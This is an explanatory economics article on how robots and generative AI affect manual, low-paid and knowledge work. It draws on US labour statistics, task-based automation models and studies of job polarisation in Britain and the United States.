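# How automating physical work affects manual and low-paid jobs, compared with automating knowledge work

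## Physical work, low-paid work and knowledge work

Automation is the use of machines or software to do work that people would otherwise do. Physical automation uses robots, harvesters and driverless vehicles to lift, assemble, carry and drive. Knowledge-work automation uses software to handle information, and since late 2022 this has increasingly meant generative AI, which produces text, code, images or speech. Physical tasks still take up a large part of American working time, so both kinds of automation could still greatly change employment, wages and the physical strain of work.

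According to official pay figures, many people who work with their hands earn more than the typical American worker, and many who work at a screen or telephone earn less. Comparing the effects of robots on physical work with those of AI on knowledge work is therefore not the same as comparing poor workers with rich ones.

### Tasks and occupations

An occupation is made up of tasks, such as packing a box or drafting a letter. Machines usually take over individual tasks rather than whole occupations, and workers then spend their time on the tasks that remain. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) notes in *Employment Projections* (2026), its ten-year outlook for American jobs, that a new technology can change the mix of tasks in an occupation without changing overall demand for that occupation.

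Economists commonly sort tasks by a scheme that David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane set out in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), and that Autor returned to in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015). Two distinctions divide tasks into four types. A task is manual if the worker does it mainly with the body, and cognitive if it mainly involves handling information. It is routine if it follows rules explicit enough to be written into a program, and non-routine if it calls for judgement and adjustment to circumstances that nobody can list in advance.

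The bureau's *Hand Laborers and Material Movers* describes two kinds of routine manual work, packing goods by hand and feeding material into machines. Non-routine manual work includes home care and electrical repair. *Home Health and Personal Care Aides* describes aides who bathe, dress and lift clients, often in the clients' own homes. Every home and client is different. *Electricians* describes workers who trace faults in existing buildings, where the broken part is sometimes hard to reach.

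Routine cognitive workers include data entry keyers, who type and verify records, and telemarketers, who solicit sales or donations by telephone. The bureau's *Data for Occupations Not Covered in Detail* lists both. Non-routine cognitive workers include general managers and the workers described in *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, who work out what users need and design programs to meet those needs.

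Jobs often combine tasks from more than one of these categories. An electrician reads blueprints and reasons from voltmeter readings, but must lift components that can weigh 50 pounds. A home health aide also keeps records of a client's condition. Researchers label an occupation "routine manual" when routine manual tasks dominate it, and two studies can label the same occupation differently. What counts as "routine" also changes with what engineers can build. Drafting a letter has never been reduced to explicit rules, so the scheme long treated it as something software couldn't do, but generative AI now drafts letters.

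### Manual work and low-paid work

The bureau put median annual pay across all US occupations at $50,980 in May 2025. The table compares pay in seven occupations with that median. Its figures are for 2025, except those for home health and personal care aides, which are for 2024, when the national median was $49,500.

| Occupation | Main type of task | Jobs | Median annual pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | Non-routine cognitive | 1,717,800 | $135,980 |
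| Electricians | Non-routine manual | 821,000 | $63,190 |
| Data entry keyers | Routine cognitive | 131,800 | $41,340 |
| Stockers and order fillers | Routine manual | 2,804,300 | $37,330 |
| Hand packers and packagers | Routine manual | 555,500 | $36,280 |
| Telemarketers | Routine cognitive | 60,900 | $35,450 |
| Home health and personal care aides | Non-routine manual | 4,347,700 | $34,900 |

The median electrician earns about 24% more than the median American worker. Some other manual trades pay even more, with the Bureau of Labor Statistics giving medians of $95,320 for power-line installers and $109,910 for lift and escalator installers and repairers. The median telemarketer, by contrast, earns slightly less than the median hand packer.

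Telemarketing is a small occupation, but the main call-centre job is a very large one. The workers in the bureau's *Customer Service Representatives* handle complaints, process orders and answer questions, typically with a high school diploma and a short spell of training. According to *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), the bureau's wage survey, they averaged $46,590 in May 2025 against $69,770 for all workers. (These are means, which a minority of very high earners pull upward, so they do not belong beside the medians in the table.)

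Scarcity probably explains the difference between the electrician and the packer. Most electricians serve an apprenticeship of four or five years and most states require a licence, while a packer learns the job in a month or less. Scarcity probably also explains the difference between the software developer and the data entry keyer, so neither difference has much to do with whether the work is physical.

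Still, low-paid work in the United States is largely physical. Eight of the ten largest occupations in the Bureau of Labor Statistics survey pay below the average, including home health and personal care aides, the largest occupation, and fast food and counter workers. A technology that took over lifting, cleaning and serving would therefore affect many low-paid workers. It would also affect some well-paid trades, but not call centre workers.

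The survey leaves out the self-employed, private households and most of agriculture, so it misses nannies whom families employ directly and much of the farm workforce. It counts 757,220 electricians, compared with 821,000 in the bureau's projections, which include the self-employed. The survey also leaves overtime out of pay, which understates earnings in trades where overtime is common.

### The machines and the software

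An industrial robot is a reprogrammable machine that moves along several axes, usually an arm that welds, paints or shifts parts in a factory. International statistics have covered these machines since 1993, which is a large part of why economists know more about them than about any other form of physical automation. According to Equitable Growth's *New working paper examines the evolution of economic thought on the impact*, researchers can count industrial robots but often cannot see other workplace technology.

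Mobile and warehouse robots carry shelves, bins or pallets across a floor, and some pick individual items. They work alongside older, non-robotic equipment, such as the high-speed conveyors and sorting systems that the Bureau of Labor Statistics mentions in warehouses. This equipment saves workers the same lifting and carrying, so a study that counts only robots will miss part of automation's effect on them. Driverless vehicles combine sensors with software that steers and brakes, and they are relevant to taxi, delivery and lorry driving.

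Databases, spreadsheets, payroll systems and telephone menus are older ways of automating knowledge work. They follow rules that a programmer wrote down, so they took over routine cognitive tasks. Generative AI learns from examples and can attempt tasks that have no written rules, including much of what programmers, writers and support agents do. It can also be introduced faster than robots, because an employer can give a thousand clerks access to a model in an afternoon, while each robot has to be bought, installed and given floor space.

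### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

When a machine takes over a task, the employer needs fewer people to do it. This displacement effect is the most visible part of automation, and on its own it would always reduce the demand for labour.

Displacement is accompanied by a productivity effect, which creates demand for workers elsewhere. If a machine is cheaper than the worker it replaces, the product costs less to make. The firm can lower its prices and sell more, or the savings can go to profits and wages that people spend on other things. Both create demand for workers in tasks that machines have not taken over. The size of this effect depends on how much the machine saves. A machine that is only slightly cheaper than the worker displaces as many people as a much cheaper one, but it creates very little extra spending.

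The relation between the two is simple to write down:

total pay to workers = value of output × labour's share of that value

In the framework of Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), automation always lowers labour's share of income, because machines do part of what people did, but it also raises output. Total pay can therefore rise or fall, depending on which effect is larger.

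The third force is the creation of new tasks in which people have the advantage over machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this reinstatement, and in their framework it always raises both labour's share and the demand for labour. Using the framework to analyse US industry data, they attributed the slower growth of employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement (especially in manufacturing), weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

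Some of these forces oppose each other in warehouses and shops, and demand for similar work in the same kind of building is moving in opposite directions. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 27,500 fewer hand packers by 2035, a fall of 5%, as packaging technology and self-checkout remove tasks. It projects 250,700 more stockers and order fillers, a rise of 9%, because people order more online and someone has to gather the goods. Not all of that rise is a productivity effect, since shopping habits would have changed to some extent anyway.

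New tasks do not guarantee good jobs or many jobs. Solar panel installers and wind turbine technicians are among the five fastest-growing occupations in the Bureau of Labor Statistics outlook, but together they add fewer than 15,000 positions in ten years. Equitable Growth gives the example of ride-hail driving, which looks new but consists of the same tasks as older driving jobs, with a different legal classification and different protections for the driver.

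### Relative falls and total falls

An occupation's share of employment can fall even as it gains jobs. The bureau projects that the number of hand labourers who move freight and stock will rise by 51,600 between 2025 and 2035, from 2,940,300 to 2,991,900, or about 2%. It projects that total employment will grow by 3.5% over the same decade, so these labourers' share of all jobs would fall from 1.73% to 1.70%. Job polarisation also refers to shares of employment, with those of high-paid and low-paid occupations growing at the expense of middle-paid ones.

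In the same outlook, office and administrative support is projected to lose 752,100 jobs, a drop of 4.0% and the largest loss of any major group. Production occupations, which include most factory work, are projected to shrink by only 0.4%. Home health and personal care aides are projected to gain 847,300 jobs, according to Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026), about one in seven of all the jobs the economy adds.

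These projections are weaker evidence about automation than they seem, because the bureau assumes that the economy will be at full employment in 2035 and that technology will advance at its historical pace. Under those assumptions, the projections can show shifts between occupations but not a general loss of jobs to machines. The bureau advises readers to look at the direction and relative size of changes more than at the precise values.

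### How researchers look for an effect

Employment counts alone do not show what caused a change. *Employed full time*, a series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's data service, FRED, shows that the number of full-time data entry keyers in the United States fell by about a quarter, from 514,000 in 2000 to 381,000 in 2007. Better software, the 2001 recession and the movement of clerical work abroad are all obvious possible causes, but the series does not separate their effects. Researchers who try to do so repeatedly use four tools.

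An exposure score estimates how much of an occupation's work a technology could do. Researchers rate whether the technology could do or speed up each of the occupation's tasks, then average the ratings, often giving important tasks more weight. In August 2026 the bureau published *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, which sorts occupations into four broad groups by their exposure to AI. TechInformed, a technology news site, reports that the categories draw on five outside sources. Three compare what AI can do with the tasks or abilities that occupations require, and two track what people use Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot for. The highest category contains 206 occupations, including web developers and customer service representatives.

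A high exposure score does not mean that jobs will be lost, because the score leaves out cost, regulation and customers' preferences, and does not distinguish tools that replace workers from those that make them more valuable. In *BLS approach to generative AI's impact on employment projections*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics used exposure scores to identify the occupations that generative AI was most likely to affect. It expected job losses in several business and office administration occupations but a mixed effect in computing.

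"Exposure" is also used more loosely, to mean that a worker's employer has the technology at all. By that definition, between 12% and 64% of US workers were exposed to technologies ranging from AI and robotics to specialised software and cloud computing, according to the Census Bureau's 2019 Annual Business Survey, with data from over 300,000 firms. Few firms had adopted AI or robots, but those that had were large.

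A difference-in-differences design compares changes. Suppose that some firms buy robots and similar firms do not. The researcher takes the change in employment at the buyers and subtracts the change at the others over the same years:

effect = (buyers after − buyers before) − (others after − others before)

The subtraction removes the effect of a recession that hits both groups equally, along with any fixed difference in size between them. The method assumes that employment in the two groups would have moved in parallel if nobody had bought a robot. Researchers check whether it did so before the purchases, which helps, but the check cannot rule out that the buyers were about to grow anyway and bought robots for that reason. If buyers take customers from non-buyers, employment at the non-buyers falls because of the robots, and the subtraction makes the robots look better for jobs than they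 are.

Researchers use shift-share exposure to compare places rather than firms. Few countries record how many robots each town has, but many record each town's mix of industries and each industry's national stock of robots. For each industry, researchers multiply its share of local workers by the national rise in robots per worker in that industry (the shift), then add up the results. For example, if 40% of a town's workers make cars, and that industry gained 5 robots per 1,000 workers nationally while the town's other industries gained none, the town's exposure is 0.40 × 5 = 2 robots per 1,000 workers. This is an estimate of what the town probably received, since its own car plant may have bought many more robots than average, or none.

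With such a figure for every town, the researcher can check whether employment or wages grew more slowly where exposure was higher. But carmakers may buy robots because sales are booming, and they may hire people at the same time, which hides the jobs lost to robots. Or they may buy robots because the industry is already in trouble, and the comparison then attributes losses to robots that would have happened anyway.

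Researchers can get around this problem with an instrument, a second variable that predicts robot purchases but affects local jobs only through those purchases. For American towns, they have used the growth of robots in the same industries in other countries, reasoning that a German or Danish factory's purchases reflect progress in robotics and not conditions in Michigan. They use the foreign figures to predict each town's exposure to robots, then relate local employment to only the predicted part of that exposure. This method fails if something else, such as a surge of imports from a new competitor, hit the same industry in every country at once.

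Even with a sound instrument, comparing towns shows only how much worse an exposed town did than a less exposed one. If cheaper cars raised spending and employment everywhere, the comparison misses that gain because both towns share it. Estimating a national total therefore requires further assumptions about how towns trade with one another.

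## Theory: which tasks machines take, and whose wages fall

### Rules, tacit knowledge and movement

For most of their history, computers could do a task only if somebody could write down its steps. Autor, Levy and Murnane used this limitation in a 2003 paper to argue that computers replace people in routine tasks, whether a bookkeeper or a machine operator performs them, and make people more productive at solving problems and persuading others. Economists call this the routine-task hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, computers could neither replace workers nor help them much in non-routine manual work such as cleaning or lorry driving.

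American job descriptions changed in roughly the way the hypothesis implies. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, compared official lists of job tasks from 1977 and 2018. About 66% of the tasks that disappeared were routine, compared with 17% of the tasks that appeared. Only 14% of the lost tasks were manual, but repetitive physical work was classed as routine, so this figure mostly describes varied physical work. A language model classified the tasks, and the researchers agreed with it on 89 of the 100 they checked by hand.

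Rules are hard to write for some work because people cannot explain how they do it. A care aide can help an unsteady client out of a bath but could not write instructions that would let a machine do it, and a manager may be equally unable to explain how she judges a job candidate. Autor named this difficulty Polanyi's paradox, after the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Autor used it to explain why computers took over so much work in the middle of the pay scale, where much of the clerical and factory work did not require the tacit knowledge that both well-paid professional work and low-paid manual work rely on.

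The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that seeing and moving, which people manage without effort, are much harder to program than the reasoning that people find difficult. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, attributes this to evolution, which has had far longer to refine grasping and balance than mathematics. As a result, nearly all able-bodied people are good at grasping and balance, and a machine has to match a very refined skill. People differ much more in mathematical ability, which suggests that evolution has refined it less. Schaal adds that AI learns a task more easily when there are many digital examples of it.

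These two obstacles used to protect many of the same jobs, but generative AI has reduced that overlap. A model can learn from examples without anyone stating the rules, and it has a vast supply of written text and code to learn from. Recordings of people gripping, lifting and wiping are much scarcer. Schaal used language models to score about 19,000 tasks on features such as these, and found that management, science and engineering were the most exposed to AI, and maintenance, farming and construction the least. The ranking shows what the theory implies but does not test it, because the scores came from language models and used no data on job losses.

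Tasks that machines do badly can still pay poorly. Autor and Thompson give the examples of boxing light items and greeting customers, which require abilities at the limit of what machines can do. Both tasks pay little because almost any adult can do them without training, even though the difficulty Moravec observed gives packers some protection against replacement.

### When a machine is cheaper than a worker

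Even a capable machine has to do the task for less money than a person. In economists' task models, a firm gives a task to a machine when

machine's hourly cost ÷ machine's hourly output < worker's hourly wage ÷ worker's hourly output

Suppose that a robot costs $25 an hour, including its purchase price, power and repairs, and packs 60 boxes in that time. A packer also packs 60 boxes an hour, and a machinist does 60 comparable units of machine work, which the robot could do equally fast. (The numbers are invented.)

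| | Cost per hour | Units per hour | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | $25 | 60 | $0.42 |
| Packer | $18 | 60 | $0.30 |
| Machinist | $36 | 60 | $0.60 |
| Packer after a pay rise | $26 | 60 | $0.43 |

The firm replaces the machinist and keeps the packer, although the robot is equally good at both jobs. It automates the middle-paid task first because that saves more money. The firm would also replace the packer if the robot became cheaper than the packer, either because the packer's wage rose to $26 an hour or because the robot's cost fell to $17 an hour (28 cents a box) while the wage stayed at $18.

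The productivity effect depends on how much automation saves. Replacing the machinist saves 18 cents a unit, or 31%. Replacing the packer on $26 saves less than 2 cents, or about 4%. Automating low-paid work can therefore displace many people and create very little work elsewhere, at least while the machine is barely worth buying.

The obstacles Polanyi and Moravec described raise the cost of automation by reducing the machine's output. If the robot fumbles with soft or oddly shaped goods and packs only 40 boxes an hour, each box costs 63 cents, and even the packer earning $26 an hour costs less per box. So a low-paid job can escape automation because the machine is slow or because the worker is paid little. Better engineering removes the first protection, and a worker who has only the second can lose it by getting a raise.

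### Why automation starts in the middle

The example took wages as given, but automation changes wages because displaced workers look for other jobs. Acemoglu and Loebbing (2026) account for this in *Automation and Polarization* with a model of a whole economy. They rank workers by skill and tasks by complexity, and each task goes to whichever worker or machine can do it at the lowest cost. The advantage of more skilled workers over less skilled ones grows with the complexity of the task. As complexity increases, machines' productivity relative to any given worker can have only one peak, so the automated tasks form a single unbroken block.

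Automation of that block starts in the middle of the line if two conditions hold. Near the simplest tasks, machines' productivity must rise faster than that of the least skilled workers as tasks get more complex. Near the most complex tasks, the productivity of the most skilled workers must rise faster than that of machines. If only the first condition fails, automation starts with the simplest tasks.

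Employers then keep people on the simplest tasks because low-paid workers cost less per unit of output than machines, as the packer on $18 did. Acemoglu and Loebbing offer this to complement Autor's explanation. The simplest tasks may stay with people because machines are bad at them, because the people who do them earn little, or both.

As machines get cheaper, the block of automated tasks expands in both directions and pushes workers into the simplest and the most complex tasks, a pattern called employment polarisation. Pay polarises as well, because workers whose skills lie closest to the automated tasks lose the most relative to workers with lower or higher skills.

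Workers can lose ground relative to others without taking a pay cut. Acemoglu and Loebbing find that real wages are most likely to fall early on, when machines do few tasks and a further drop in their price saves little. Later, each price drop applies to many tasks, and every worker's pay can rise. Average pay always rises in their model, but they attribute this to its assumptions that machines are available at a constant cost, doubling all inputs doubles output, and markets are competitive.

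### How machines reach the lowest-paid work

As machines get cheaper, they can eventually take the simplest tasks too. Polarisation then stops, and every further fall in the price of machines widens pay gaps along the whole scale, with the least skilled workers doing worst. Low-paid workers may therefore fall behind those in the middle even after a period of keeping pace with them or gaining on them.

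Acemoglu and Loebbing's result does not hold for every kind of machine. Automation reaches the simplest tasks only if the least skilled workers are less productive, relative to machines, in the simplest task than in the most complex one. If the reverse is true, machines never take the simplest task, however cheap they become. If even the most skilled workers are more productive, relative to machines, in simple tasks than in complex ones, machines eventually take over from the most complex tasks down. Software that can write a program but cannot clean a bathroom is a step towards this last case. Acemoglu and Loebbing's estimates point to automation that reaches the simplest tasks, but they are based on American wages and automation between 1980 and 2016, before generative AI.

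A minimum wage has much the same effect in the model as the packer's rise to $26. It raises the cost of having people do the simplest tasks, so automation moves from the middle to the bottom, and the least skilled workers lose their jobs. This happens only if machines have a comparative advantage in the simplest tasks over the least skilled workers still employed. A shortage of low-skilled workers can also move automation to the bottom, because it raises their pay. Acemoglu and Loebbing cite the end of the Bracero programme, which had brought Mexican labourers to American farms. The United States shut out about half a million of them, and farms replaced them with machinery.

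In a simulation, raising the minimum wage from $10.35, the average across US states in 2022, to about $16 increases pay by up to 10% at the bottom of the scale and reduces it by up to 5% at the top. Employment falls by about 10%, with the entire loss at the bottom. The loss is this large largely because the model assumes a competitive labour market, in which employers already pay workers the full value of what they produce and cannot absorb a rise. Studies of actual minimum-wage increases, discussed below with low-paid industries, are a better guide to the size of the loss.

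### A simulation of AI

Acemoglu and Loebbing also simulated two further waves of automation. Between 1980 and 2016, equipment and software in the United States became 79% cheaper after adjusting for inflation, and the first simulation repeats that fall. Automation moves further down the pay scale than it did in that period, and inequality grows more. Wages at the bottom still rise, because the tasks machines already do also become cheaper, which benefits everyone.

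In the AI simulation, machines become better at tasks towards both ends of the line, which people still do, but no better at the tasks machines already do best. Total output rises by the same amount as in the simulation of cheaper machines, but low-skill workers do worse and the highest-skilled do better. More of the gain comes from displacing people, and less from making existing machines more productive.

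This result matters for low-paid workers, but it rests on a questionable description of AI. The model ranks all tasks from simple to complex without separating physical tasks from mental ones, so a telemarketer and a hand packer, who earn about the same, would rank close together. The simulation gives machines new abilities in low-paid tasks, which in the United States are largely physical. It therefore fits AI that controls robots better than AI that writes and answers questions. If AI's progress stays mostly in text and code, fewer low-paid manual workers should be directly displaced than the simulation implies, though they could still face competition from people who lost office jobs.

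### Which part of the job disappears

In most task models, firms can assign each task separately, so an employer could hire someone to do only the hard parts of bookkeeping. Autor and Thompson assume that an occupation is a bundle of tasks and that a worker must be able to do all the ones machines have not taken over. They rank tasks by expertise, the training or know-how a task requires. In their model, workers can do any task up to their own level of expertise and none above it.

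The effect of automation on pay and employment depends on which tasks it removes. If software does the easy tasks, the remaining work is harder on average. Fewer people are qualified for it, so pay rises and employment falls. If software does the expert tasks, more people can do the remaining work, so employment rises and pay falls. Pay can therefore rise in one occupation and fall in another, even if both have the same exposure score.

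Autor and Thompson illustrate this with two kinds of clerk whose routine tasks computers took over. Pay is hourly and adjusted for inflation.

| Occupation | Jobs, 1980 | Jobs, 2018 | Pay, 1980 | Pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

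Accounting clerks stopped doing basic bookkeeping and spent more time on problems that needed judgement. Their pay rose by 39%, and almost a third of the jobs disappeared. Inventory clerks had done some expert work, such as checking stock against specifications and computing prices. Once computers took over that work, the clerks were left with counting, weighing and stocking, which most people can learn quickly. The number of jobs nearly tripled, while pay fell by 13%.

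Automating knowledge work can directly hurt manual workers by removing the part of their job that not everyone could do. Inventory clerks, for example, had a partly physical job. Computers, not robots, automated the information-handling part, and the job became more manual and worse paid.

### Evidence from 303 occupations

Autor and Thompson tested their account on 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018. They measured expertise by the vocabulary in official task descriptions. A word scores highly if it is rare in general reading and mostly confined to one subject, as "elasticity" is to economics. Old-fashioned words such as "mop" score too highly until the researchers correct for them, and vague descriptions understate the expertise in managers' work. But occupations with higher scores paid more, even among occupations with similarly educated workers.

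They then worked out which tasks each occupation had lost and gained. Where those changes raised the expertise score by a tenth of a standard deviation per decade, pay grew by about 1.8% more per decade than elsewhere, and employment by about 5% less. Separately from expertise, a 10% increase in the number of tasks went with about 3% higher pay and 14% higher employment.

These are correlations, and something other than automation may have changed both the tasks and the pay. To get closer to a cause, Autor and Thompson calculated how each occupation's expertise would have changed if all its routine tasks from 1977 had vanished. Relative to other occupations, pay later fell where losing those tasks would have lowered expertise and rose where it would have raised expertise. This helps explain why pay in routine occupations has often held up while their employment shrank.

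The test's results for employment are much weaker. With all occupations included, the estimated effect on jobs is close to zero. It becomes large and statistically clear only after the researchers drop four occupations in which employment collapsed: telephone operators, and the operators of lathes, textile machines and office machines. They have a reason to drop these, since their model assumes that every occupation keeps some tasks that only people can do, and these four apparently did not. But this makes the theory less useful to workers who want to know whether a job will survive at all than to those who want to know how automation will change it.

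Autor and Thompson could not tell how much of the fall in pay came from cuts for existing workers and how much from less qualified people joining the occupation. Their employment prediction also depends on customers buying a lot more of a service when it becomes cheaper. If they don't, jobs can disappear. Autor and Thompson accept that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen because businesses need only so much bookkeeping.

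Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent* (2026), describes another way the remaining tasks can gain value. A lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents can spend the time on strategy, and if one weak part can ruin a case, better strategy makes the rest of the work worth more. The gain depends on whether extra attention improves the result, as it plausibly does in law and medicine. A packer whose only remaining task is to clear jams has less to improve. Gans also points out that firms can redesign the job, for example by splitting the remaining tasks between specialists. The bundle of tasks that Autor and Thompson take as fixed then no longer exists.

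### What robots cost and what software costs

Schaal describes robots as tangible and rivalrous, meaning that one firm's use of a robot prevents another's, and algorithms as intangible and non-rivalrous. Once a developer has trained a model, each additional user adds mainly computing costs. Schaal therefore warns against assuming that AI will affect wages and employment the way industrial robots did.

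When firms compare unit costs, low wages protect workers less from software than from robots. At full-time hours, the median telemarketer and the median hand packer in the United States both earn about $17 an hour. A robot that competes with the packer needs motors, a gripper and floor space, which set a minimum on its cost. If the telemarketer makes ten calls an hour, each call costs $1.70 in wages. If software can make a call for 20 cents, the telemarketer's wage would have to fall to $2 an hour to match it. Firms also have to pay to check the software's mistakes and fit it into their systems, but once it is installed, each additional call adds little cost.

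Robots also come in whole units, and a small employer may not have enough work to keep one busy. A machine that stands idle half the day costs about twice as much per box as one that runs all day. Acemoglu and Loebbing describe a 2024 model by Ales and colleagues in which small-scale producers automate tasks of medium complexity, and only large-scale producers automate the simplest ones. By that reasoning, a big warehouse would automate packing well before a corner shop did, even if both paid the same wage.

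### The skill premium

Robots and AI may also push the skill premium, the pay gap between more and less educated workers, in opposite directions. Earlier research found that robots widened this gap by holding down the wages of low-skill workers much more than those of high-skill workers. Bloom, Prettner and colleagues (2023) start from this finding in *Artificial intelligence and the skill premium* and model an economy where robots compete with less skilled workers and AI competes with more skilled ones, though neither is a perfect replacement.

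In such an economy, more AI lowers skilled workers' pay by competing with them. It also increases the total supply of skilled work, which raises demand for the unskilled work that goes with it. In this kind of model, the skill premium falls if AI is a closer substitute for skilled workers than unskilled workers are. That seems likely for much legal or programming work, where unskilled workers are poor substitutes, but less likely where AI still needs a skilled person to direct it.

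Acemoglu and Loebbing's simulation gives the opposite result, with AI widening inequality. The results differ almost entirely because the models make different assumptions about whom AI replaces. Bloom and colleagues assume it replaces high-skill workers. In Acemoglu and Loebbing's model, AI spreads towards both ends of the skill range and displaces many low-skill workers, while the most skilled keep their tasks. Neither model can show which assumption is right, because that depends on what AI can do and on who loses work when firms adopt it.

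A smaller skill premium does not necessarily mean that low-paid workers earn more, because the premium can also shrink when graduates' pay falls.

### Crowding into manual work

Some people who lose cognitive work may turn to manual jobs. In *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) examine how a government should set taxes and subsidies when this can happen. They assume that conventional machinery raises cognitive workers' pay relative to manual workers' pay, that AI lowers it, and that a larger supply of manual labour lowers the relative pay of manual work. While AI is weak, the best policy in their model is to tax conventional machinery and subsidise AI. Once AI has cut cognitive pay so far that manual jobs attract cognitive workers, the best policy is to tax AI and subsidise machinery and manual labour.

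Whether crowding threatens manual workers depends on the assumption about labour supply. If former clerks apply for warehouse jobs, employers can fill those jobs at lower wages. But Growiec and colleagues do not show that this is happening. Workers in their model cannot change type, so none move from offices to warehouses, and the model provides no estimate of how many would move or how far manual pay would fall.

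Earlier automation provides some indirect evidence. Autor and Thompson cite a 2022 study by Acemoglu and Restrepo whose results suggest that workers displaced from routine jobs mainly pushed down the wages of less educated workers. This was because displaced workers could take jobs that needed less expertise, but rarely jobs that needed more. However, ranking jobs on a single scale of expertise exaggerates how easily people can move down it. A redundant programmer, for example, may have more training than an electrician and still be unable to wire a house.

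The competition would therefore affect some manual occupations more than others. A former clerk can learn packing quickly but would need years of training to work as an electrician. Newcomers would probably enter packing, shelf-stocking and other quickly learned jobs first, which are already among the worst paid. The productivity effect could offset some of the damage, since cheaper legal, financial and software services leave households and firms with more to spend on deliveries, repairs and care. Manual wages would then depend on whether that spending grows faster than the number of people looking for manual work.

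## Occupational statistics and the hollowing of middle-paid jobs

Occupational employment data provide a rough check on the theory that machines take over middle-paid tasks first. The share of workers in middle-paid occupations has fallen for decades in the United States, Britain and much of Western Europe. Economists disagree more about what happened to low-paid work over the same period.

### How economists measure polarisation

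Researchers rank occupations by typical pay, usually in a starting year, sort them into groups and track each group's share of total employment. Eurofound (2014), the European Union's agency for research on working life, sorts jobs into five groups of equal size, while other studies use three or ten. In this invented example, total employment grows from 100 workers to 120 over 20 years.

| Occupations by initial pay | Workers at start | Workers at end | Share at start | Share at end | Change in share (points) |
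|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-paid | 30 | 38 | 30% | 31.7% | +1.7 |
| Middle-paid | 40 | 42 | 40% | 35.0% | −5.0 |
| High-paid | 30 | 40 | 30% | 33.3% | +3.3 |

This is job polarisation, even though the middle-paid group gained two workers. If the low-paid group had ended with 33 workers and the high-paid group with 45, the low-paid share would have fallen to 27.5%, and economists would call the change upgrading. The middle-paid share falls by the same amount in both cases, so the difference is whether the low-paid share rises or falls.

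Occupations stay in their original groups even if their pay changes. A waiter who gets a large raise still counts as low-paid, so the chart doesn't show whether low-paid work has become better or worse paid.

### Britain from the 1970s to the 1990s

Goos and Manning described job polarisation in Britain in *Lousy and Lovely Jobs* (2004; journal version 2007). They used a survey in which employers report the pay, hours and occupation of a sample of their workers. That survey misses many part-timers, so they also used the Labour Force Survey, which is smaller but closer to a random sample. They ranked about 370 occupations by median hourly wage.

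Most economists at the time thought that technology favoured skilled workers over unskilled ones, in which case employment growth should have risen steadily with pay. Goos and Manning found large gains in the best-paid fifth of jobs, smaller gains in the worst-paid tenth and losses in between. To test the pattern, they fitted a curve to all the occupations:

growth in log employment = β₀ + β₁ × log initial wage + β₂ × (log initial wage)²

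A negative β₁ with a positive β₂ produces a U shape. For 1979 to 1999, the estimates were −4.54 for β₁ and 2.11 for β₂, which puts the bottom of the U at a wage about 4% below the national median. Counting hours instead of workers also produced a U, so the growth of part-time work does not explain it. The U also held for men alone, but for women alone it was statistically clear only when each occupation was split by industry.

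The individual occupations fit the theory less neatly.

| British occupation | Workers, 1979 | Workers, 1999 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care assistants and attendants | 103,837 | 539,407 | +419% |
| Software engineers | 34,009 | 171,769 | +405% |
| Shelf fillers | 49,699 | 97,144 | +95% |
| Checkout operators | 112,816 | 218,581 | +94% |
| Cleaners | 854,535 | 649,362 | −24% |
| Coal-face workers | 76,301 | 5,095 | −93% |
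| Boring and drilling machine setters | 29,276 | 1,731 | −94% |

The numbers of care assistants and machine setters changed as the routine-task hypothesis implies. Contrary to the hypothesis, more than 200,000 cleaning jobs disappeared, although the work is low-paid and hard to automate. Four of the ten lowest-paid occupations shrank. Coal-face workers had a higher median hourly wage in 1979 than software engineers, so they were not middle-paid, and their jobs disappeared mainly because Britain closed its pits.

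Goos and Manning also split the change in each broad occupational group's share of employment into two parts. The "within industries" part is the change in the group's share of jobs inside each industry. The "between industries" part comes from the growth or decline of the industries that employ the group. The groups below are listed from highest-paid to lowest-paid, with changes between 1979 and 1999 in percentage points of total employment.

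| Occupational group | Total change | Within industries | Between industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | +3.7 | +2.8 | +0.9 |
| Managers and administrators | +5.6 | +5.3 | +0.3 |
| Associate professionals and technicians | +4.5 | +3.4 | +1.0 |
| Craft workers | −7.9 | −3.5 | −4.4 |
| Plant and machine operatives | −5.2 | −1.4 | −3.8 |
| Clerical and secretarial workers | −2.1 | −5.4 | +3.3 |
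| Personal and protective services | +3.5 | +1.7 | +1.8 |
| Other, mostly unskilled manual work | −3.4 | −3.6 | +0.2 |
| Sales | +1.3 | +0.5 | +0.8 |

Middle-paid physical and office jobs both declined, but in different ways. Clerks' share of jobs fell within nearly every industry, though the growth of service industries, which employ many clerks, offset more than half of that loss. For craft workers and machine operatives, most of the loss came from the decline of manufacturing. Machines may have contributed to that decline, since an industry whose productivity rises quickly can need fewer people, but imports and changes in what people buy also contributed.

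Care and security jobs gained share of employment, but the group that includes labourers and cleaners lost almost as much, so low-paid manual work as a whole barely grew.

### The United States and the growth of service jobs

David Autor, Lawrence Katz and Melissa Kearney reported a similar pattern for the United States in 2006. They found that low-paying and high-paying jobs had both gained employment share since the 1990 census, according to Siu and Jaimovich's *Automation and the middle class* (2019). *The Growth of Low-Skill Service Jobs* (2013), by Autor and David Dorn, covered 1980 to 2005. Its chart, which Siu and Jaimovich reproduce, shows that employment shares grew at the very bottom of the pay scale and from about the 60th percentile upwards. The shrinking middle therefore included many jobs that paid less than the median.

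Autor and Dorn argue that low-paid work grew because the falling price of computing led firms to employ fewer clerks and machine operators. Many of these workers had no degree and could not move up into professional jobs. Cleaning, care and food service were open to them because the work takes little training and machines could not do it.

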